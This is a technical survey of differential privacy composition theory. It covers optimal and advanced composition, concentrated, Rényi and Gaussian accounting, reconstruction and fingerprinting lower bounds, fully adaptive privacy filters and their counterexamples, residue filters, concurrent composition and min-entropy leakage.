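Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each loss, so it leaves some room for improvement. Kairouz and colleagues removed it by identifying the worst case exactly, and the worst case is the noisy bit. Steinke gives a short construction. For an ε-differentially private procedure with output distributions P and Q on two neighbouring datasets, define

A = (e^ε P − Q) / (e^ε − 1) and B = (e^ε Q − P) / (e^ε − 1).

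Let P and Q be the output distributions of any ε-differentially private procedure on two neighbouring datasets, with ε > 0. Define A = (e^ε P − Q)/(e^ε − 1) and B = (e^ε Q − P)/(e^ε − 1). Both are probability distributions, because each sums to 1 and neither is ever negative, since P and Q are within a factor of e^ε of each other. Suppose a noisy report of a bit is correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which makes it ε-differentially private. If we draw an output from A when the report is 0 and from B when it is 1, the output has distribution P if the true bit is 0 and Q if it is 1. The procedure's output on these two datasets is therefore post-processing of a noisy bit, so k such releases can reveal no more than k noisy bits do.

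The rest is counting. If l of the k reports are true, the loss is (2l − k)ε. The best possible total is the smallest ε′ for which

Σ C(k, l) × (e^(lε) − e^(ε′ + (k − l)ε)) / (1 + e^ε)^k ≤ δ,

where C(k, l) is the number of ways to choose l reports out of k and the sum runs over every l whose loss exceeds ε′. For the 100 releases this gives 4.77, and no theorem that knows only the value of ε for each release can give less. Ordinary statistics can reach this limit. Kairouz and colleagues show that counts protected by geometric noise, a whole-number version of Laplace noise, do so whenever one person affects all k counts. With ten releases, the optimum is 0.999, so the plain sum was almost exactly right.

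Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not raise the optimal bound, because the worst case at each step is a noisy bit whatever those answers were. Vadhan and Wang extend the simulation to systems that answer a series of queries from an analyst, and show that one noisy bit is enough to reproduce the whole exchange. The advanced and optimal bounds therefore also hold when an analyst queries several such systems concurrently under pure ε-differential privacy.

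Unequal parameters make the calculation much harder. When all the εᵢ are equal, only the number of true reports matters, which leaves k + 1 cases. When they differ, it matters which reports are true, and there are 2^k possible subsets, more than 10^30 for 100 releases. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2016) derives the exact formula as a sum over subsets and proves that computing it is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This holds even if every δᵢ is zero and the εᵢ add up to less than a small constant.

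However, the optimal ε is easy to approximate. If all the εᵢ are multiples of a small step, many subsets have the same total, so a program can process them together. Murtagh and Vadhan adapt a method for counting solutions to knapsack problems, in which items of different weights have to fit under a limit. For any tolerance η, their algorithm overshoots the optimal ε by at most η, with a similarly small relative error in δ. Its running time grows roughly with k³/η. Murtagh and Vadhan built the algorithm into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish. In their tests with equal parameters, the exact optimum was 30 to 40 percent below the 2010 bound.

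### Zero-concentrated and Rényi privacy

Composed releases satisfy many (ε, δ) pairs at once, with a smaller δ for each larger ε. Keeping only one pair after each step discards the others, so the bound on the total gets looser as steps accumulate. Researchers have therefore developed measures that describe the whole distribution of the privacy loss and still add easily.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy uses a single parameter ρ. A procedure satisfies it if, for all neighbouring datasets and every t ≥ 0,

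mean of e^(tZ) ≤ e^(t(t + 1)ρ).

A normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ meets this condition with equality, so the definition requires the upper tail of the loss to be about as light as that distribution's. For independent releases, the mean of e^(t(Z₁ + Z₂)) is the product of the separate means, so the exponents add, and so do the values of ρ. Steinke proves that the values of ρ also add for adaptive queries.

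An ε-differentially private release satisfies the condition with ρ = ε²/2. In the running example each release has ρ = 0.005, so 100 releases have ρ = 0.5. To turn this back into an (ε, δ) guarantee, note that e^(t(Z − ε)) is greater than 1 whenever Z exceeds ε. The probability of exceeding ε is therefore at most e^(t(t + 1)ρ − tε). Choosing the best t gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)),

which is 0.5 + 5.26 = 5.76, in line with the sharper advanced bound. Steinke also gives a tighter conversion, which brings the figure down to 5.22. A direct appeal to the central limit theorem would not work here. Its general guarantee allows an error of order 1/√k in the probabilities, about 0.1 for 100 releases, and the accountant needs accuracy to one in a million.

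Rényi differential privacy sets a separate limit for each order α > 1 on the Rényi divergence, ln(mean of e^((α − 1)Z)) / (α − 1). At any fixed order the limits add across releases, including adaptive ones. Zero-concentrated privacy is the special case in which the limit is αρ at every order.

In machine learning, where each training step uses a random batch of the data, a curve of limits describes the privacy losses better than one value of ρ because the losses don't have a simple bell shape. If each person's record enters a batch independently with probability p, an ε-differentially private step on that batch has a privacy loss of at most ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)) for the dataset as a whole. With p = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is about 0.017. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2020), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, credit Abadi and colleagues'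 accounting method for noisy training, which tracks moments of the privacy loss, with saving a factor of order √ln(k/δ) over k steps.

### Gaussian privacy and trade-off functions

Privacy can also be described as a statistical test. An attacker sees the output and has to decide whether it came from D or D′. One possible error is a false alarm (deciding on D′ when the truth is D), and the other is a missed detection (deciding on D when the truth is D′). Kairouz and colleagues show that (ε, δ)-differential privacy is equivalent to two inequalities that every such test must satisfy:

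false alarm rate + e^ε × missed detection rate ≥ 1 − δ,

and the same with the two rates swapped. A trade-off function gives the lowest possible missed detection rate for each false alarm rate, and therefore contains the full curve of (ε, δ) pairs.

A procedure satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ if telling D from D′ is at least as hard as telling whether a single measurement came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a count gives μ = 1/σ, because one person changes the count by at most 1. The squares of the parameters add under composition, so the total is √(μ₁² + … + μ_k²). This is because someone with k independent noisy measurements can do no better than combine them into one weighted average, which separates the two cases by exactly this many standard deviations.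 With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss is exactly normal with ρ = μ²/2, so adding the squares is equivalent to adding the values of ρ.

At ε = 0.1, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 14.1. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gives μ = 0.0707 per count and 0.707 for 100 counts. Steinke's exact conversion turns this into ε = 3.31 at δ = one in a million. An attacker who accepts a 5 percent false alarm rate can detect the person at most 17 percent of the time. With only the pair (3.31, one in a million), the inequalities above would allow a detection rate of up to 96.5 percent at the same false alarm rate. The full trade-off function is worth keeping because the single pair doesn't capture most of the protection.

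### Convolving the losses numerically

When no formula fits, a computer can calculate the distribution of the total loss Z directly. If the individual losses are independent, this is the convolution of their distributions, which gives each total the combined probability of all the ways to reach it. For two noisy bits at ε = 0.1, the total loss is +0.2 with probability 0.276, 0 with probability 0.499 and −0.2 with probability 0.226. The exact δ for a given ε is the mean of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − Z)), and computing it for 100 bits reproduces the optimum of 4.77. For continuous noise, the program places the losses on a fine grid, rounding each one up to the next grid point so that the result is still a valid upper bound.

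The table gives the total ε for ε = 0.1 per release and δ = one in a million. The plain sum needs no δ.

| Method | 10 releases | 100 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Advanced composition (2010) | 1.77 | 6.31 |
| Advanced composition, sharper mean term | 1.71 | 5.76 |
| Zero-concentrated privacy, tighter conversion | 1.47 | 5.22 |
| Exact optimum | 1.00 | 4.77 |
| Gaussian noise of the same variance | 0.94 | 3.31 |

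The last row describes a different kind of release, so it doesn't contradict the optimum. Kairouz and colleagues prove that the same variance formula is sufficient for both Laplace and Gaussian noise, and they argue from this that Gaussian noise has no special advantage under composition. That is correct for the rate of growth, but in this example the total for Gaussian noise is still about 30 percent lower.

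### Exponential mechanisms and the price of adaptive choice

Repeated use of the exponential mechanism also gives a smaller total than the best bound that covers all mechanisms. The exponential mechanism selects an item from a list, such as the most common diagnosis in a hospital, and favours items with higher scores. Each item's probability is proportional to e^(ε × score / 2s), where s is the most that one person can change any score. For any two neighbouring datasets, the mechanism's losses lie in an interval of width ε instead of 2ε. *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* uses this to halve the fluctuation term. Dong and colleagues also reduce the mean term to about ε²/8 per release. For 100 selections at ε = 0.1, their formula gives a total of about 2.75.

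Here the attacker does gain from choosing adaptively. Dong and colleagues treat the running total as a random walk that the attacker wants to push above some level. At each step the attacker picks a number t between 0 and ε, and the total then either rises by t or falls by ε − t. Larger rises are less likely. At ε = 0.1, choosing t = 0.05 gives a rise of 0.05 with probability 0.51, while t = 0.09 gives a rise of 0.09 with probability 0.10. An adaptive attacker can try for large rises when the total has fallen behind and for smaller, likelier ones when it is ahead, which isn't possible if every t is fixed in advance. Adapting doesn't help against ordinary ε-differentially private procedures, because the noisy bit is always the worst case for privacy.

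Dong and colleagues prove that, for k ≥ 4 selections with equal ε, an adaptive attacker forces a strictly larger δ than a non-adaptive one at every total from 0 up to (k − 3)ε. From (k − 1)ε upwards, the two values of δ are equal. They believe that the gap is small, and their calculations support this for moderate k, but the exact adaptive formula is too slow to compute for large k. They also warn that the gap may be much larger when the values of ε differ. For now, a dashboard with a fixed set of questions can use the tighter non-adaptive result, which takes about k² steps to compute, but a service where analysts choose each question after seeing the previous answer needs the adaptive bound. These results assume that each ε is fixed in advance. If analysts can also change ε as they go, the accounting requires a privacy filter.

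### Lower bounds from reconstruction and fingerprinting

These theorems greatly reduce the noise needed. Suppose a statistics office wants to publish 10,000 counts with a total ε of 1 and δ of one in a million, and one person can affect all of them. Under the plain sum, each count needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 14,100. With Gaussian noise and zero-concentrated accounting, a standard deviation of about 535 is enough. For k counts, the noise per count grows with √k instead of k, and attacks show that some growth is unavoidable.

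Dinur and Nissim published the first reconstruction attack in 2003. Suppose each of n people has one secret bit, and a system answers how many people in any chosen subset have a 1, always with an error of at most E. An attacker asks about every subset, then searches for any list of bits whose counts are all within E of the answers. Among the people whom this list wrongly gives a 1, the true count is 0 and the list's count is the size of the group. Both counts are within E of the system's answer, so the group contains at most 2E people. The same argument applies to people wrongly given a 0, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker recovers at least 960 bits. The attack works regardless of how the system produces its errors or what privacy guarantee its designers intended.

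Asking about every subset takes 2^n queries, which is impractical. Fingerprinting arguments give a limit for far fewer. Steinke considers n people with k yes-or-no attributes each, and a procedure that publishes an estimate of the share of people with each attribute. If the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private with δ ≤ 1/(100n), and k is at least 200(e^ε − 1)²n, then on some dataset its typical (root-mean-square) error is at least

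√k / (16n(e^ε − 1)), or 1/10 if that is smaller.

For 1,000 patients, 10,000 attributes and ε = 0.1, the error is at least 0.059, or 59 patients per count. The constants are far from tight, since Gaussian noise that met this guarantee at δ = 10⁻⁶ would have a standard deviation of several thousand. But the lower bound and the noise both grow with √k, so better accounting can improve the total only by a factor that doesn't depend on k.

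In the proof, each attribute has a frequency chosen at random between 0 and 1, and each person has the attribute with that probability. A person's score is the sum, over all attributes, of the published share's deviation from this frequency multiplied by the person's own deviation. People in the dataset shift the published shares slightly towards their own data, so their scores tend to be positive. If the shares are exact, the average score is k/(6n) for people in a dataset of n people and k attributes, and zero for outsiders. With 1,000 people and 100,000 attributes, members score about 17 on average, while outsiders' scores have a standard deviation of about 1.8, so an attacker can easily tell them apart. Researchers call this a tracing or membership inference attack.

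Accurate answers therefore require the members' scores to total about k. Differential privacy limits these scores, because replacing one member with an outsider can change the distribution of the output only slightly. Ignoring constants and the small contribution of δ, a typical error of a limits each member's average score to about εa√k, so the n members together have at most about nεa√k. Their total can reach k only if a is at least about √k/(nε).

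A mechanism can answer many more queries when the answers are closely related. Dwork and colleagues build a summary of the whole dataset that answers a very large set of counting queries with an error of roughly √n times the logarithm of the number of queries. This doesn't conflict with the lower bound, because their error also contains the square root of the logarithm of the number of possible records. With k free yes-or-no attributes there are 2^k possible records, so that factor again grows with √k. The improvement holds for data with few possible records, where a summary can use the overlap between queries. Composition theorems can't account for that overlap because they add up the privacy loss of each query separately.

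Changing the definition of privacy does not remove the lower bound either. Steinke points out that the fingerprinting proof uses differential privacy in only one step, to limit how much a member's average score can differ from an outsider's. Any other definition that implies a similar limit leads to a similar lower bound.

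## Budgets spent as results come in

The composition theorems so far require the analyst to fix the number of releases and the ε of each one before the first query. Fully adaptive composition removes this restriction. For example, an analyst whose early results aren't useful can switch to queries with a smaller ε, which are noisier but use less of the budget.

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced this setting with a simple example. An analyst asks counting queries one at a time, receives answers with Laplace noise, and stops as soon as an answer exceeds a threshold. The number of queries, k, depends on the answers and could be very large, so kε can't be calculated beforehand and the program doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any useful fixed ε.

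When the analyst decides along the way when to stop, the plain sum still works with the actual number of releases, k. For any sequence of answers, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the ε values along that sequence, however the analyst chose them. Advanced composition can fail if the actual k is put in afterwards, because the theorem limits the loss, except with probability δ, after a number of releases chosen beforehand. An attacker who has two particular datasets in mind can compute the loss of each answer as it arrives and stop when the total happens to be high. The same problem arises in clinical trials. A test with a 5 percent false-positive rate at any fixed sample size has a rate of about 37 percent if the researcher looks at the data after each of 100 observations and stops at the first significant result.

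### Filters and odometers

Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this setting. A privacy filter enforces a privacy budget (ε, δ) set in advance. Before each query, it checks the privacy parameters of that query and all earlier ones, then either allows the query or halts the interaction. The filter is valid if the total privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the analyst follows. The whole interaction is then (ε, δ)-differentially private. A privacy odometer has no preset limit. After each query, it gives an upper bound on the privacy loss so far, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these bounds hold.

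When all the parameters are fixed in advance, the same composition theorem works for both filters and odometers. When analysts choose them along the way, an odometer's guarantee is harder to achieve. Suppose each query returns a noisy bit with ε = 0.1, and δ is one in a million. A filter that allows 100 queries has to keep the running loss from exceeding 5.76 throughout. An odometer based on the same formula would show 1.71 after ten queries and 5.76 after 100. The loss would have to stay below this rising bound at every step, so it would have many more chances to exceed it.

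The difference persists however long the interaction runs. After k queries, the loss is typically within a few multiples of ε√k of its mean, but its largest excursions from the mean grow faster, by a factor of order √(log log k). Rogers and colleagues construct a filter that matches advanced composition up to constant factors, and prove that no odometer can match it in some parameter ranges. Their odometer is worse than the advanced composition formula by a factor of at most about √(log log n) for a dataset of n people. For a million people, that factor is about 1.6, ignoring constants, so the gap between filters and odometers matters more in theory than in practice.

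An odometer reading also gives a weaker guarantee, because nobody knows it until the analysis ends. Such after-the-fact guarantees suit analysts who reduce the noise step by step until a result is accurate enough and then report the privacy loss. In *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026) prove that one common definition of these guarantees, which lets the loss exceed the reported bound with probability at most δ, is not preserved under post-processing.

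A bound on the probability that the privacy loss exceeds a threshold can fail when outputs are merged. Suppose a release has outputs a, b and c, with probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001 under one dataset and 0.3, 0.7 and 0 under its neighbour. The loss exceeds ln 2 only for c, which has probability 0.001. Merging a and c into a single output gives it probabilities of 0.601 and 0.3. The ratio is now just above 2, so the loss exceeds ln 2 with probability 0.601, and the bound of 0.001 no longer holds. Räisä and colleagues show that neither the definition with δ = 0 nor a version they base on Rényi privacy has this defect. A valid filter avoids the problem because its final guarantee is ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

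### Filters that cost nothing extra

A filter is free if the limit it places on the running total is also the guarantee for the whole interaction, with no increase to account for the analyst adapting to earlier results. Free filters exist for pure, Rényi, zero-concentrated and Gaussian differential privacy.

| Measure | The interaction continues while | Guarantee for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Σεᵢ ≤ ε | ε-differential privacy |
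| Rényi, at one order α | sum of the limits at α ≤ r | limit r at order α |
| Zero-concentrated | Σρᵢ ≤ ρ | ρ |
| Gaussian | Σμᵢ² ≤ μ² | μ |

For pure privacy, the argument is the one already given for the plain sum. For zero-concentrated privacy, a short proof shows how the filter copes with costs that depend on earlier answers. Let Zᵢ be the privacy loss of release i, and for any t ≥ 0 define

W_n = exp(t(Z₁ + … + Z_n) − t(t + 1)(ρ₁ + … + ρ_n)).

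The earlier answers determine ρ_n, and the definition of zero-concentrated privacy limits the mean of e^(tZ_n), given those answers, to at most e^(t(t + 1)ρ_n). The mean of W_n given the same answers is therefore at most W_(n−1). Since W starts at 1, its mean never rises above 1, even at a stopping time that depends on the answers. The filter keeps the sum of the ρᵢ at most ρ, so e^(t × total loss) is at most W × e^(t(t + 1)ρ). Its mean is then at most e^(t(t + 1)ρ), which is the definition of zero-concentrated privacy with parameter ρ. The same proof works for Rényi privacy, using only t = α − 1.

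Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, use this idea to build a filter for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. They treat each (εᵢ, δᵢ) release as a mixture. With probability 1 − δᵢ it behaves like a release with ρᵢ = εᵢ²/2, and with probability δᵢ it may reveal anything. The analyst may continue as long as

½Σεᵢ² + √(2 ln(1/δ′) Σεᵢ²) ≤ ε

and the sum of the δᵢ stays within a separate allowance δ″. The whole interaction is then (ε, δ′ + δ″)-differentially private. This is the advanced composition formula for unequal parameters, with the same constants, whereas the filter of Rogers and colleagues had much larger ones.

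Suppose the budget is ε = 5.76 with δ′ = 10⁻⁶. Under the formula, the squares of the εᵢ can then add up to 1, which is enough for 100 queries at ε = 0.1. After 80 of them, 0.2 of that total is left. If one more query will settle the matter, the analyst can run it at ε = √0.2, or about 0.45. If the results are still unclear, the analyst can run 80 more queries at ε = 0.05. The analyst may base this choice on the first 80 answers. A plain-sum filter with the same budget would have stopped after 57 queries at ε = 0.1.

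Such a filter could already be built from the Rényi filter of Feldman and Zrnic, but each release had to satisfy a stricter, pointwise form of (ε, δ)-privacy. Rogers and colleagues cite a conversion to that form that doubles ε and replaces δ with 2δ/(εe^ε), which is about 18δ at ε = 0.1. The mixture argument avoids this conversion. Whitehouse and colleagues also improve the odometers. One version is as tight as advanced composition at a single point chosen beforehand, and another is within a doubly logarithmic factor of it at every point.

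Free filters also allow a separate privacy budget for each person. When a model trains on noisy sums of individual contributions, a record that contributes little to a step loses little privacy in that step. The size of each contribution depends on the current model, which depends on earlier noisy outputs, so theorems that require privacy losses fixed in advance do not apply. With one filter per record, the system can drop each record when its budget runs out and continue training on the rest. It must keep the remaining budgets secret because they depend on the data.

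### The exact filter and its counterexample

Full adaptivity barely worsens the bound compared with the advanced composition formula, as Whitehouse and colleagues conclude. But for 100 noisy bits that formula gives 5.76, while the exact optimum is 4.77. A natural way to close the gap is to use exact accounting inside the filter. Before each query, this filter computes the exact distribution of the total loss for the queries chosen so far and the proposed one, as if the analyst had fixed them all in advance. It allows the query if the resulting trade-off function stays within the budget.

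*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) independently prove that this filter is invalid. It can fail in as few as two steps, and the noisy bit gives an example that can be checked by hand.

The first release reports the secret bit, and the report is correct with probability 0.9. For the second release, the analyst has two options. Option A reports the bit again in the same way, with fresh noise. Option B publishes the true bit with probability 0.09 and otherwise publishes nothing. The budget is ε = ln 72, about 4.28, and δ = 0.09. This is far looser than any sensible budget, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

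If the analyst always takes A, the reports "0, then 0" have probability 0.81 when the bit is 0 and 0.01 when it is 1. The excess over the allowed factor of 72 is 0.81 − 0.72 = 0.09, which just fits the budget. No other pair of reports is more likely when the bit is 0 than when it is 1. If the analyst always takes B, a published 0 has probability 0.09 when the bit is 0 and cannot occur when it is 1. Every other outcome has a ratio of at most 9, so the excess is again 0.09. By symmetry, the same figures hold with 0 and 1 swapped, and the filter accepts both plans.

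Suppose the analyst takes A after a first report of 0 and B after a first report of 1. Consider the event that the releases are "0, then 0" or "1, then a published 0". This event has probability 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.819 if the bit is 0, and still 0.01 if the bit is 1. The excess is 0.819 − 0.72 = 0.099, which exceeds the budget of 0.09 even though every step passed the filter.

An attacker gains by choosing the second release to suit the first answer. After a report of 0, another noisy report from A can push the evidence past 72 to 1. After a report of 1, a report of 0 from A would only cancel the first, while B can still reveal a 0 with certainty. The trade-off functions of A and B cross, so neither is worse for privacy at every false alarm rate, and an attacker can benefit from having both available. With no false alarms allowed, A gives a detection rate of zero and B gives 9 percent.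 At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, A gives 45 percent and B only about 14 percent.

Tran and colleagues find the same failure in subsampled Gaussian mechanisms, the usual building block of private machine learning. In these mechanisms, each record takes part in a training step only with some probability. In their example, that probability is one half and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A particular record shifts the first output by 1.3 if it takes part. If the first output is at most 0.65, the record's shifts in the next two steps are 0.1 and 10; otherwise, both are 2. The trade-off functions of these two continuations cross, and choosing between them based on the first output lets the attacker learn more than either fixed plan allows. A shift of 10 standard deviations is extreme, but Tran and colleagues note that crossings are common, including with Laplace noise.

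Restricting the filter to pure ε-differentially private queries does not fully fix it. Regehr and colleagues show that exact accounting is then safe for two queries but can fail for three. It can fail because the analyst can choose between one larger query and two smaller ones. Two noisy bits at ε = 0.1 can produce a loss of 0.2, while a single noisy bit at ε = 0.15 cannot. But the single bit changes the probability of some event by 0.075, and the two smaller ones change it by at most 0.050. Their trade-off functions therefore cross. The plain-sum filter remains valid for such queries because it counts the full worst-case loss of both smaller queries.

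### When exact accounting is safe

Both groups trace the failure to a lack of total order among the possible continuations. One release dominates another if post-processing the first can reproduce the second on both datasets, or equivalently, if the first's trade-off function is nowhere higher than the second's. Statisticians call this the Blackwell order. A family of releases is totally ordered if one member of every pair dominates the other. If all the possible continuations are totally ordered, the same one is worst after every first answer, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing the continuation based on that answer.

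Regehr and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases that do not arise in practice, the natural filter is valid for every budget exactly when all combinations of the allowed queries are totally ordered. Gaussian noise on a count meets this condition, because several such releases together are equivalent to one with a larger μ, and any two values of μ are comparable. Releases like option B, which reveal everything with some probability and nothing otherwise, also meet it, but most other families do not. Even with a well-behaved budget, the filter can fail for general queries under a Gaussian budget and for (ε, δ) queries under an (ε, δ) budget, as in the example above.

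Tran and colleagues prove a similar condition, but their proof that the filter fails without it assumes the trade-off function's slope changes smoothly, which rules out releases with discrete noise. They added this assumption after Regehr pointed out a gap in an earlier version. Regehr and colleagues' theorem also covers discrete noise, including the rounded distributions that accounting software uses.

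To find the true worst case, Regehr and colleagues treat the interaction as a game and solve it backwards. If a rule determines which queries the analyst may ask after each history of costs, then

worst case = sup over allowed first queries L of (L ⊕ worst case of what may follow L).

Here ⊕ combines two loss distributions by convolution, and the supremum takes the largest δ at each ε. This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool of dynamic programming. It computes the value of each position in a game from the best move and the value of the position that move leads to.

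For the two-step example, the equation uses the δ of the second release at the ε left after the first loss. The first report is correct with probability 0.9 and then has a loss of ln 9, which leaves ln 72 − ln 9 = ln 8, where A has a δ of 0.1 and B has 0.09. The report is false with probability 0.1 and then has a loss of −ln 9, which leaves ln 648, where A has a δ of 0 and B still has 0.09. Taking the larger δ in each case gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.099, which is what the attacker achieved. The natural filter computes the total for A and the total for B and then takes the maximum, which is only 0.09. To be safe, it would have to take the maximum before averaging over the first answer.

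### Residue filters

The Bellman equation also leads to a repair. Instead of adding up what the analyst has spent, a residue filter keeps track of what remains. Budgets here are whole loss distributions, and a query L may run if the current budget B dominates it. The filter then replaces B with a new budget B′ chosen so that B′ and L together stay within B:

B′ ⊕ L ≤ B.

Any rule for choosing B′ that satisfies this condition gives a valid filter. The proof is by induction on the number of queries. If whatever follows L stays within B′ for every possible answer to L, then the whole interaction stays within L ⊕ B′, and so within B. The analyst may still choose between continuations with crossing trade-off functions, but B′ has to dominate all of them.

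The filters for pure and Gaussian privacy already have this form. A query with parameter ν reduces a Gaussian budget of μ to √(μ² − ν²), which combines with ν to give exactly μ. The Rényi filter satisfies an analogous condition on a single number.

Regehr and colleagues use the idea to improve the Gaussian filter for queries that are not Gaussian. The simple filter finds the smallest ν for which a Gaussian release dominates the query, then deducts ν² from μ². For a noisy bit with small ε, it deducts about (π/2)ε². To dominate the bit, a Gaussian release must be able to change the probability of some event by at least as much as the bit does, about ε/2, so ν must be about ε√(π/2). Over many queries, the variance of the privacy loss is what matters, and this variance is (π/2)ε² for the Gaussian release but only about ε² for the bit.

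The residue filter skips this replacement and directly finds the largest μ′ for which a Gaussian budget μ′ and the actual query together stay within μ. When the remaining budget is large compared with the query, it deducts about 8 ln cosh(ε/2), which is close to ε². At ε = 0.1, the simple filter deducts 0.0157 per query and the residue filter about 0.0100. With a budget of μ = 1, the simple filter therefore accepts 63 noisy bits, and even an analyst who fixed everything in advance could have no more than 100.

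For sequences whose ε values are drawn at random from a range, in the limit of large budgets and small queries, the residue filter accepts on average as many pure queries as non-adaptive accounting would, and π/2 times as many as the simple filter (about 57 percent more). The gain shrinks somewhat for larger queries. In Regehr and colleagues' plots, the ratio of budget use is about 1.56 for small queries and 1.50 for large ones. Full adaptivity can therefore require almost no extra budget under exact accounting, but the filter needs some unused budget, and the result covers pure queries under a Gaussian budget. Similar filters for private machine learning have not yet been worked out.

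Tran and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for fully adaptive interactions. If the means and variances of the losses add up to nearly the same totals on every path, the whole interaction is approximately Gaussian. From this they derive a simple filter for subsampled Gaussian mechanisms, which are used in machine learning. The filter's error vanishes as the sampling rate approaches 0 or 1, but not at the sampling rates people use in practice. In simulations of 10 billion training runs at a sampling rate of 0.1, the error in the probabilities was about 0.01, and the filter underestimated the privacy loss. That error is far larger than a target δ of one in a million, so with such a target the filter estimates the privacy loss but doesn't guarantee a bound on it.

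### How badly the natural filter can fail

In the two-step example, the attacker exceeded the permitted δ by 10 percent. Longer interactions could do more damage, and Regehr and colleagues put a limit on it. Suppose the natural filter enforces an (ε, δ) budget with δ below 1/4, over at most k queries that are symmetric, meaning that the loss distribution stays the same when the two datasets swap places. The interaction then satisfies (χ(ε + 1), χδ)-differential privacy, where χ is at most a constant times

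(log k + log(1 + 1/ε)) × log(1/δ).

The proof sorts privacy losses into size classes, each covering losses up to twice as large as the class below. Because of symmetry, a random choice among noisy bits, one for each class, can approximate any query. A filter with a separate budget for each class is at least as permissive as the natural filter. Except with a small probability, everything the analyst sees in that simpler system is post-processing of a fixed collection of noisy bits, to which the ordinary theorems apply.

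The limit is too weak to rely on in practice. With 1,000 queries and δ of one in a million, the product of logarithms is already about 95, before including any constant factor, and multiplying ε by 95 leaves no useful protection. Regehr and colleagues did not try to optimise the bound, and they leave open whether it has to grow with k. The theorem rules out a complete failure of the natural filter, but a residue filter or the filter of Whitehouse and colleagues is a better choice for anyone who needs a specific guarantee.

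### Several interactions at once

Analysts also gain freedom when they can switch between several mechanisms that keep a hidden state between queries. One well-known mechanism of this kind draws a noisy threshold once and then reports, for each query, whether the noisy count exceeds it. In concurrent composition, an analyst interleaves queries to several such mechanisms, so a query to one may depend on another's answer. This can happen when two organisations run separate query systems on overlapping populations.

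Interleaving mechanisms might weaken privacy even if each mechanism is private by itself. Vadhan and Wang point to a precedent in cryptography, where standard zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why, can lose that property when one prover runs several at the same time. The usual proof of composition for differential privacy doesn't apply directly to interleaved mechanisms, because it fixes what the analyst saw from the first mechanism before bounding the privacy loss from the second. This requires the first interaction to finish before the second starts.

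One way around this is to change the dataset from D to D′ for one mechanism at a time. At each step, an imaginary analyst simulates all the other mechanisms and queries only the one that changes, so that mechanism's guarantee applies. As with group privacy, this gives the right total for ε but inflates δ.

For pure privacy, Vadhan and Wang give a sharper argument based on the simulation described earlier, in which a procedure that receives a single noisy bit can reproduce a mechanism's whole exchange with an analyst. The same procedure must work for all analysts, because in a concurrent setting the questions to one mechanism depend on the answers of the others. With k mechanisms, one can therefore draw all k noisy bits before the first question. Everything after that is post-processing of those bits, whatever order the analyst asks in, so interleaving the questions adds no privacy loss.

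Later work extended this to the other common definitions. Regehr and colleagues credit Vadhan and Zhang with proving that concurrent composition is post-processing of ordinary composition for trade-off functions, which covers (ε, δ) and Gaussian privacy. They also credit them with proving that interleaving adds no privacy loss beyond ordinary composition for Rényi and zero-concentrated privacy. They credit Haney and colleagues with the case in which the analyst interleaves the mechanisms and also chooses their privacy parameters along the way. That case reduces to fully adaptive composition of ordinary releases, so a filter that is valid for one query at a time is also valid when queries overlap. The natural filter already fails for one query at a time, so the reduction does not make it valid.

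## How min-entropy leakage adds up across channels

Unlike a bound on privacy loss, min-entropy leakage depends on the attacker's prior, so it does not always add up as neatly. The rules are simplest for min-capacity, the maximum leakage over all priors. The min-capacity of a channel C is log₂ K(C), where K(C) is the sum of the column maxima of C. For the noisy bit, K is 1.8.

### Separate secrets

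Suppose two people hold independent bits and report them through separate noisy channels, and an attacker wants to guess both. The priors multiply and so do the table entries, so the best guess for each pair of outputs consists of the best guess for each output:

V(π₁ × π₂, C₁ × C₂) = V(π₁, C₁) × V(π₂, C₂).

The prior vulnerabilities also multiply, so the leakages add exactly. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of guessing the pair rises from 0.25 to 0.81. The leakage is log₂ 3.24, or 1.696 bits, which is twice the 0.848 bits leaked for a single bit.

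Min-capacities also add exactly when the channels have separate secrets, a result that Kawamoto and colleagues credit to Barthe and Köpf. This holds even if the secrets may be correlated, because a uniform prior over all pairs of secrets produces the largest leakage, and the secrets are independent under that prior.

Under a particular correlated prior, the leakage can differ from the sum. Suppose the two people are siblings whose bits are both 0 with probability 0.4, both 1 with probability 0.4, and 0 and 1 in either order with probability 0.1 each. The attacker still does best to believe both reports and is right 81 percent of the time. But the chance of guessing both bits correctly without the reports is now 0.4, so the leakage is only log₂ 2.025, or about 1.02 bits.

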